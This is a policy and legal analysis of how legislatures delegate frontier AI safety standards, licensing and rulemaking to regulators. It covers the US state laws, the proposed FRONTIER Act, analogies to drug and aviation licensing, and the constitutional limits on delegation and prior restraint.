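# Delegating Frontier AI Standards and Licensing to a Regulator with Binding Future Rulings

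## What would be delegated, and what the law requires now

Frontier AI regulation applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending. A legislature that wants to limit the risks from these models can write every duty into the statute, or it can delegate, giving a regulator the power to decide some of the duties later in decisions that bind as law. The regulator can be a public body or a private one under public supervision. Many proposals for frontier AI depend on delegation because the technology changes faster than legislatures amend statutes. This is difficult for developers because they become subject to the law before anyone knows what it will require of them.

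Training a frontier model can take several months, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), and a developer cannot recover the computing time it has used. Suppose a developer starts a training run in February and expects to finish it in June. The law in force in February lets a regulator set the conditions for releasing a new model, and in April the regulator changes those conditions.

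### Standards, licences and orders

The April decision could be a standard, a licensing decision or an order. People who talk about "giving a regulator power over AI" often don't distinguish between these.

A standard is a requirement that applies to every covered developer. For example, the regulator might require any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon to pass outside testing before release. Each developer judges for itself whether its model complies. If it releases a model that doesn't, it pays a penalty afterwards.

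A licence is permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. The law may require one for a company, a model, a training run or an auditor. Under a licensing law, the developer in the example cannot lawfully release its model in June unless the regulator has approved it, so a delay by the regulator would block the June release just as a refusal would.

With orders, by contrast, release is lawful until the regulator forbids it, so if the regulator is slow, the public stays exposed while the developer carries on. An order also applies to one developer on one set of facts and is often issued in a hurry, as when the US government cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

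A legislature can grant any of these powers without the others, though they depend on each other. A body that grants licences without published standards has to set its standards one application at a time, so a developer planning a training run can't find out beforehand what it will have to meet.

A ruling is any binding decision the regulator makes after the law passes, whatever its form. How well a developer can predict a ruling depends on the regulator's discretion, meaning the range of decisions it may lawfully make on the same facts. A statute that tells the regulator to require outside testing of every model above a fixed amount of training compute leaves almost no discretion, while one that lets it impose whatever conditions it thinks public safety needs leaves a great deal. A drastic power can still involve little discretion if the statute limits it to one narrowly described situation.

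Much of what regulators publish, including advice, is not binding. A regulator may also publish expectations, such as guidance documents, to explain how it thinks developers should behave or how it intends to interpret the law. A developer that departs from them does not break the law by doing so, though it may later have to explain why. A binding decision, by contrast, changes what the developer may lawfully do.

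State law can make federal guidance binding, even if federal officials wrote it as advice. Under the California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's own reporting rules. A developer may then declare that it will follow the guidance instead. Once it has done so, failing to meet the guidance violates state law.

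### Why proposals leave the power open

Anderljung and colleagues set out the reasoning in a 2023 white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They started from three features of frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear without the developer expecting them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer struggles to prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to the weights of LLaMa in February 2023, users had posted them on several websites.

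Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a process for writing and revising safety standards, with AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives taking part. The second would give regulators visibility into what developers are doing, through disclosure, reporting, audits and whistleblower protections. The third was a set of mechanisms to secure compliance, ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licensing.

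The standard-setting block is the one that requires open-ended power. In 2023 nobody had a robust set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so no legislature could have written one into a statute. The paper proposed creating a process for developing standards first, then letting those standards become legal requirements over time.

The paper distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. A deployment licence resembles drug regulation, where a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. Development licences are rarer, but the paper cited US rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. It argued that a deployment licence alone might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before release and developers use models internally, sometimes heavily, before the public sees them. Overseeing development would also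 give the regulator information it needs to revise its rules.

The same paper contains many of the arguments against moving quickly. Rules written too early could become hard to change, and heavy ones could hinder safety research and other work. A regulator without enough expertise depends on the industry for information and could be captured by it. Regulation can also strengthen the leading companies. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and they did not think the models of 2023 met that test.

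That last judgement is now out of date. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, this led the Trump administration to consider government review before release for the first time. The worry about ossification still applies. Faster progress makes fixed rules outdated sooner, which strengthens the argument for delegation, but it also makes the eventual rulings harder to foresee.

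Legislatures did not follow the 2023 plan. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models that year, but the most ambitious state bill, California's SB 1047, met heavy industry opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully. CSIS found that the most burdensome approaches failed across the states, while bills close to existing industry practice became law.

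### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that mentions internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

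Binding frontier law therefore comes from three states, California, New York and Illinois, whose laws share a template. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October by the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, covers the same three. The laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold in mid-2026, but analysts cited in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws reach developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, and legislators estimated that the three states make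 up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | within 15 days | within 72 hours | within 72 hours |
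| Outside audit | optional; developer discloses its use of outside evaluators | optional; same disclosure | every year from 2028 |
| Filing before developing or deploying | none | from 2027, renewed every two years | from 2027, renewed every year |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
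| Power to make rules | may designate equivalent federal reporting rules | may implement the act and add reporting duties | may designate equivalent federal rules; no general power |

Each law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a model's help with weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or escape from control. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, how it protects model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and how it handles risks from internal use.

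None of the three statutes sets those thresholds. The developer chooses them, and the state may fine it for breaking its own framework. In this sense, the legislatures have delegated standard-setting to the companies. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. In the February example, the developer is therefore the party best placed to change the release conditions halfway through the run.

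The public bodies received much less. In California, the Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology, but it can only send recommendations to the legislature. Its review must consider how far a company could determine, before it begins training, whether the law will cover it. This goes a small way toward addressing the problem of training runs already under way, but it concerns only which companies are covered, not their duties. Under AGORA's text, the Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only to designate federal equivalents.

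When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of California's text but goes further by creating an office inside the Department of Financial Services with authority to make rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT), calls this authority broad and contrasts it with California's lack of a similar general power. The department has almost a decade of experience in cybersecurity enforcement, and DWT thinks it may seek a similar leading role in AI.

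The description of the office's rulemaking power as "broad" needs some qualification. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and consider further reporting and publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples all concern information, such as details of what happened after an incident. The act does not require a model to reach a given level of safety before release, so a rule imposing one would have no obvious duty to implement. An ambitious office might try to regulate safety levels indirectly, by specifying how much detail a framework must contain, but it could not easily tell the developer in the example to hold back its model.

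One New York provision, which Illinois copied, resembles licensing but only requires registration. From 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without having a current disclosure statement on file and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contact persons, and the act gives the office no ground for refusing a developer that files correctly and pays. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

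Illinois differs in having private auditors judge compliance. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains no general rulemaking clause, but it requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency duties, describe material deviations and assess internal controls. TechNet, an industry group, objected that this would have private actors make highly subjective determinations, WTOP News reported. The objection has some force, since the act refers auditors to generally accepted standards and best practices in a field that has few of either. However, an unfavourable audit does not by itself stop a model. California moved in the same direction in September 2026, when Newsom signed one bill creating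 a framework for independent AI audits and another creating a state registry of auditors, the journalist Richard Ramos reported.

So no state body could do in April what the regulator in the example does. State laws provide most of the visibility into AI development that Anderljung and colleagues wanted, with penalties to enforce it, but they include little public standard-setting and no licensing of models. These laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they judge too burdensome, and several federal proposals would displace those laws.

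### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto, and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. On 4 December AP reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could go into a final law. Lawmakers had also not agreed whether federal rules should displace state rules, or whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI. Even so, more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety and innovation, and some Republicans have introduced proposals to slow AI development. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to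 displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

Developers have put forward blueprints of their own. The main proposals from members of Congress, drawn largely from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, are these:

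- Great American AI Act: a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 and later split into separate bills; it would displace state laws on how developers build models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision.
- FRONTIER Act: the safety part of that draft, introduced on 23 July 2026, with risk plans, incident reports, review by independent verification organisations (private assessors that government licenses) and emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce.
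- Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists.
- AI Kill Switch Act: Representative Ted Lieu's proposal that companies keep the technical means to shut their systems down, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security may order a shutdown when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents.
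- SAFE AI Act: Senator Mark Warner's plan for a process to test and verify models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency.
- Human Control Over AI Act: a bill that Representative Ro Khanna is reportedly preparing, to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing more capable ones) until federal safeguards are in place.
- Scott Wiener's agenda: a plan from the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, now elected to the House, for federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

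## How a regulator's decisions become binding

A regulator has only the powers that a statute gives it, so the reach of its future rulings depends on the statute's wording. The FRONTIER Act, the fullest federal example, would have a new official write binding rules for developers' safety frameworks, but it would not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

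The bill lapses if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues say Trahan's rewrite would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a revised summary on 19 November but no full text, so the July wording is the only complete version.

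### From statute to fine

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties in three tiers, each of which includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
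| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

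A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test, counting its affiliates. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended the link to spending as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. The revenue test is harder to justify. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor, however capable its models were.

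Suppose officials want every large developer, before releasing a model, to have an outside laboratory test whether it provides help with biological weapons. The bill does not require such a test. Section 4 only requires a developer to explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess the risk that a model will cross the developer's own thresholds. But section 3 orders the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill creates, to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and these requirements must address each of the nine topics in section 4. The Under Secretary could try to include the outside test in them.

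The minimum requirements are due 180 days after enactment, as are the rules for licensing IVOs and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to require new disclosure. The Under Secretary must then review the framework rules at least once a year and make whatever updates are "necessary or appropriate". Most of the Under Secretary's open-ended power comes from this updating clause, because Congress would not have to vote again on anything the Under Secretary added.

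Each rule has to go through notice and comment, the standard federal procedure for making regulations. The Under Secretary publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with an explanation. Courts expect the explanation to answer significant objections, and they can strike down a rule the agency has not reasoned through. A final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication and then binds like a statute. An agency can skip the procedure for guidance, or for "good cause", such as an emergency.

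This procedure would give developers some warning. In the February example, a final rule published in April could bind the developer from May, before training ends. But the regulator would probably have published its proposal around the turn of the year, before training began. The developer could have objected then, though it would not have known which parts of the proposal would be in the final rule. The bill requires 180 days' notice to companies before a change to the coverage thresholds takes effect, but no similar notice for a change to the framework rules.

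The first deadline looks too tight. If the Under Secretary allowed 60 days for comments, about four months would remain to set up an office, draft three sets of rules and answer the objections. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill leaves the office badly unprepared because it creates the office in one line of the definitions, authorises no funding and grants no special power to hire experts. The June discussion draft had given similar duties to CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI centre, and authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. If the rule setting minimum requirements were late, large developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after enactment. They would have only the list in section 4 to work from, which resembles what the states already require.

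The July text also may not bind developers to the minimum requirements in section 3. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, frameworks must conform to those requirements, but section 4 of the bill contains no such duty. It requires a framework to satisfy section 4's own list, and its penalty clause covers violations of "this section". A developer could publish a framework that covers all nine topics, leave out the outside test, and argue that it had not violated section 4. The government would reply that minimum requirements are pointless unless developers have to meet them, and a court might well agree. But courts are wary of punishing anyone for breaching a duty that a statute only implies. Adding a few words to section 4 to require frameworks to meet the minimum requirements would settle the question.

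Once the outside test is in a developer's framework, it is binding, because section 4 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. An independent auditor reports each year on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. The auditor has no instruction to check the framework against the Under Secretary's rules, so a developer that left the test out could still receive a clean audit. Only the very large developers also face an IVO, which assesses whether the framework is good enough.

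An unfavourable audit carries no penalty by itself, and the Under Secretary cannot impose fines. To penalise the developer, the US Attorney General or a state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports under the bill must sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. If a court treated a missed test as a continuing violation, a year of it could cost the developer $365 million. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the very large tier. For a company at the bottom of the large tier, 50 days at the maximum penalty would take three years' revenue. The bill does not list factors for the court to consider when choosing a lower penalty.

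Seeking a penalty in court is slower than imposing an administrative fine, but it avoids a constitutional problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, which an agency's own tribunal cannot provide.

The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This one condition on operating amounts only to registration, as in New York. The penalty is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

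### What a licence changes

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release its model if it hears nothing from the regulator, whereas a licensing law requires it to wait for approval.

American drug law has at different times treated a regulator's silence as approval and as refusal. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless officials objected or extended the period. Congress changed this in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Since then, companies have had to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug before selling it. The same law made companies prove that their drugs work, but the new default had a separate effect, because a drug now stayed off the market if officials were too busy to review its application.

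A legislature can also have the default switch from prohibition to permission after a fixed time. A company may begin human trials of a drug 30 days after filing its plan with the FDA, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer plan a release date with some confidence. Delays would still be possible, because officials who are running out of time can refuse an application just to prevent automatic approval.

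The default also determines who has to produce evidence. Under licensing, the developer has to show that its model is acceptable before releasing it, whereas otherwise the government has to learn that a model is dangerous and then build a case. This makes licensing attractive where the harm would be large and hard to reverse. When Trump administration officials considered government review after Mythos, one idea was a mandatory scheme like the FDA's, according to Charlie Bullock in Lawfare. The drawback of licensing is that it delays useful models. Officials may accept these delays too readily, since the public blames them when an approved product kills people but seldom notices when a good one is delayed.

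### Companies, models and auditors

*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) describes a proposed federal charter that every AI company would need to enter the business and stay in it. The plan combines the continuous supervision of national banks with the kind of testing the government requires for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Companies that don't comply would have to shut down.

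*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a plan in which a new National AI Charter Authority would approve charters for companies worth less than $1 billion, while larger ones would need approval from Congress. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. Executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and boards would have seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, in addition to the company's charter.

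Under this approach, Congress would not delegate the decision to charter the largest companies. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can alter legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, so each of these charters would in effect be a statute. The Second Bank of the United States had such a charter. President Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832, and the charter expired four years later.

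A delay by an agency would be less dangerous to a company than a delay by Congress. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a business that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity can keep operating until the agency decides. No such rule covers Congress, so a stalled vote in the tenth year would make a company's whole business unlawful unless the eventual bill provided otherwise.

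Ten years is also a long time in AI, so a chartered company would face most of the rulings that mattered to it between renewals, when the Authority tested its systems or its inspectors triggered a shutdown. It is unclear who would need a charter, because the proposal is a framework with no bill text and, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, does not define "AI company".

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a narrower case for regulating companies, which concerns whom the law should cover and applies with or without a licence. They argued that training compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now get large gains from letting a model reason for longer after training. Rules attached to a single model also miss risks that arise elsewhere in a company,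 such as theft of its algorithmic secrets or heavy internal use of an unreleased model. They suggested identifying companies by features such as their total spending on AI research and development, which would exclude start-ups and universities.

Regulating the company also helps a developer that is worried about future rulings, because a regulator can demand better security or a stronger internal review without holding up a finished model. But a spending threshold would miss a company that spends little and still builds a dangerous model, perhaps by training on a larger rival's outputs. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Training compute determines whether the law covers a developer, and company-wide revenue and spending determine how many duties it has.

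Licensing each model would follow the practice in aviation, drugs and nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, and the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular uses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. This resembles the split between development and deployment licences that Anderljung and colleagues described for AI.

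Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined this model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that this approach, applied simply, would fit frontier AI badly for four reasons. Officials would struggle to define the product, and they would face harms whose probability nobody can estimate. Those harms could spread far beyond the AI model's users. Many different actors also contribute to a model's development and use, so the company applying for the licence controls only part of what happens.

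Drugs mostly avoid these difficulties. A tablet has a fixed composition, trials can estimate its side effects in patients like those who will take it, most of the harm falls on those patients, and one manufacturer is responsible for what is in the packet. Approval regulation works best under roughly these conditions. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval regulation for AI. They thought regulators could learn from lighter forms of regulation first, while testing methods improved, and their objections would weaken as that happened.

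Defining the product is difficult even in aviation. In 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a design first certified in 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A frontier developer may change a model many times a year, and each time somebody would have to decide whether it was still the licensed product. The FRONTIER Act needs a similar line for its "substantial modifications", which include releasing a model's weights or adding a new feature if the change calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that makes such a modification only has to publish another report under that bill, but under a model licence it could have to withdraw the product from the market.

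The FRONTIER Act instead has the Commerce Department license the auditors (IVOs). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this because it draws on specialists' expertise and leaves the department to intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensing the auditor also protects developers from official delay. A very large developer must retain an IVO within a year of the first suitable one being licensed, so if the Under Secretary licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. The public would bear the risk of that delay, as it does wherever release is lawful by default.

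### How far Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the courts decide how much of it Congress can delegate. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), they have asked whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow. The test is lenient. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this test in only two cases, both in 1935, and has accepted instructions as broad as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest".

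The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecoms companies to fund services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and hospitals, but it had set no numerical limit on the amount. The challengers argued that the contributions were a tax, so Congress had to specify a figure or a cap. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Congress had made clear what policy the FCC should pursue and where its authority ended. The money had to be "sufficient" for the purpose, which the majority read to mean that the FCC could collect no less and no more than the programme needed.

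Congress could let a regulator decide how strict AI safety standards should be without setting a numerical limit itself. But the US Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that Congress must give more guidance when the power is wider. Congress would need to give a regulator a clearer principle for licensing every frontier model than for writing rules about incident forms.

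The FRONTIER Act would probably survive a court challenge. It defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm and how it comes about, and it lists the topics that framework rules must address. Its weakest point is that it does not state how strict those rules should be. The bill's benchmark is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it applies this to IVOs and their assessments, not to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. Extending the benchmark to those requirements would make the bill easier to defend in court and give developers a better idea of what to expect, although people could still disagree widely about how to weigh a general-purpose model's benefits against a small chance of disaster.

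Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research* and would enforce stricter limits on delegation. Drafters who expect a law to last for decades have reason to include more guidance for the regulator than the current majority requires.

The major questions doctrine has more practical force. Under it, courts expect Congress to have clearly authorised any agency power of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to hold that an older provision of the Clean Air Act did not authorise the Environmental Protection Agency to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

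*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) concerned a statute that lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. President Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most countries. The Court ruled six to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs. Only three justices in the majority, John Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The case therefore strengthened the doctrine less than one might expect from the result, but both groups agreed that a general power to "regulate" imports did not include a power as significant and specific as imposing tariffs.

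By the same reasoning, courts would be unlikely to read an instruction from Congress to "regulate frontier models" as authority for an agency to license them. This gives developers some protection against surprise, since a regulator could not easily turn a reporting law into a licensing law ten years later. Congress could still create a licence by writing one into the statute.

Under *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may give weight to the agency's views. For the previous forty years, under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts had accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court recognised that Congress can still give an agency discretion, either by expressly giving it the job of defining a term or filling in details, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges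 then check that the agency has stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, and they leave the choice itself to the agency.

Express grants matter much more as a result. For example, the FRONTIER Act's third rulemaking requires the Under Secretary to set criteria for what counts as a "substantial modification", and a court should respect any reasonable criteria. (The July text cites the definition by letter although the definitions are numbered, one of several faulty cross-references, but a court could probably see what Congress meant.) But the bill does not give the Under Secretary the power to decide whether developers must conform to the framework rules, so a court would interpret section 4 afresh.

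Before 2024, a legislature could leave a gap in an AI law and expect the regulator to fill it as technology changed. Now the statute has to say that the regulator may fill the gap. This helps developers see where future rulings may change their duties, because they can check the law for express grants of authority. But where no grant exists, the meaning of a duty may stay uncertain until a court rules, years after the developer had to act on it.

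### Speech and due process

A clear grant of power can still violate individual rights. The main objection to licensing AI models is based on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that require the government's permission before someone speaks or publishes. If releasing a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it looks like a prior restraint.

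The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish source code. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him in 1999. It treated the source code as expression and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a decision and no adequate review in court. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

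Supporters of licensing can answer that model weights differ from source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights are numbers that nobody wrote by hand or can read as a message. Even where code is speech, the government may regulate what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the law was aimed at the program's function. A licence that depends on whether a model can help build a weapon is also based on function. This argument is weaker if the regulator starts to judge a model's political opinions or tone.

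A model's output raises a separate problem because it conveys words and ideas to users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but that preliminary ruling can't settle the question. The free-speech objection to licensing is probably strongest for open-weight models, where release means publishing a file, and weaker for models that a company runs as a service.

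The design of the licence could matter as much as how courts classify models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship to have a short fixed period for decisions, prompt review by a court, and a burden of proof on the censor. Later cases added that definite standards must limit the discretion of officials who license speech. An AI licensing law with a deadline, published tests and quick access to a judge would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge even if a court applied the First Amendment. The government's burden of proof would be the hardest safeguard to accept, because one purpose of licensing is to make developers produce the evidence.

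Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, gives developers two further arguments. The first is that they must have fair notice of what the law forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had aired indecent material, because the FCC had tightened its policy only after the broadcasts. An AI regulator would likewise struggle to fine a developer in June for a release in March that met every rule then in force. But a developer that began training in February under one set of release conditions has no general right to release under them in June if the regulator has since changed them.

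Courts also tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation than in criminal law or rules about speech, partly because companies can ask the regulator what a rule means. A regulator that answers such questions in writing strengthens its defense against claims that its rules are too vague.

Developers can also argue that they deserve a hearing before a decision goes against them. A company that already holds a licence has a stronger case than a first-time applicant, because revocation takes away something it had. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws a licence, except in cases of wilful violations or threats to public health or safety. A regulator worried that a model might cause a catastrophe could often use the safety exception, so the hearing might come only after the model was offline.

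### Two clauses compared

Suppose Congress wanted to control the release of frontier models and considered two drafts. A vague one might read:

> The Under Secretary may regulate frontier AI models in the public interest.

A more specific one might read:

> No large frontier developer may release a frontier model without a licence from the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary shall grant a licence if the model passes tests of whether it gives non-experts material help in making a biological weapon capable of killing more than 50 people. The Under Secretary shall set those tests by rule at least 180 days before applying them, and may by rule define "material help". If the Under Secretary does not decide within 60 days, the licence takes effect. The Under Secretary shall give written reasons for any refusal, and the developer may seek expedited court review.

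| Doctrine | Vague clause | Specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle | Probably passes | Passes |
| Major questions | Unlikely to support a licence | Passes, because Congress has named the power |
| *Loper Bright* | Court decides for itself what "regulate" includes | Court accepts a reasonable definition of "material help" |
| First Amendment | Likely to fail if release counts as speech | Defensible, though not certain |
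| Due process | Depends on the rules that follow | Probably passes |

The vague clause would survive the test people most often associate with delegation. Courts have accepted "public interest" before, although they might want more guidance for a power over a whole industry. The clause fails later, when the Under Secretary tries to use it for something important. A licensing scheme would face a major questions challenge, and judges would not defer to the Under Secretary's view that "regulate" covers licences. The regulator might keep a reporting rule but lose the licensing scheme, and developers could spend several years in litigation before they knew which rules survived.

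The specific clause grants a far more drastic power but is legally more secure. Congress has stated that release requires a licence, which answers the major questions objection. The Under Secretary can still change the tests and redefine "material help" as models improve, and courts should respect those choices if they are reasonable. The 180-day notice, the deadline and the court review answer much of the First Amendment and due process case against the clause. But the developer would still have to pass the tests before release, and a court that saw the licence as a prior restraint on speech might reject that requirement.

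The one serious drawback of the specific clause is that it covers only biological weapons. If the greatest danger in 2029 came from autonomous cyberattacks, the Under Secretary would still have to license a model that passed the biological tests, whatever else it could do. Congress could fix this by replacing the reference to biological weapons with the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which also covers autonomous crime, cyberattacks and escape from control. The regulator could then add new tests without new legislation, and the clause would still specify the power and the harm it is meant to prevent. A developer reading the clause in February would know that it needed a licence and what dangers the tests could address, but not how hard the tests would be by the time its next model was ready.

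## Whether a developer can accept rulings it cannot foresee

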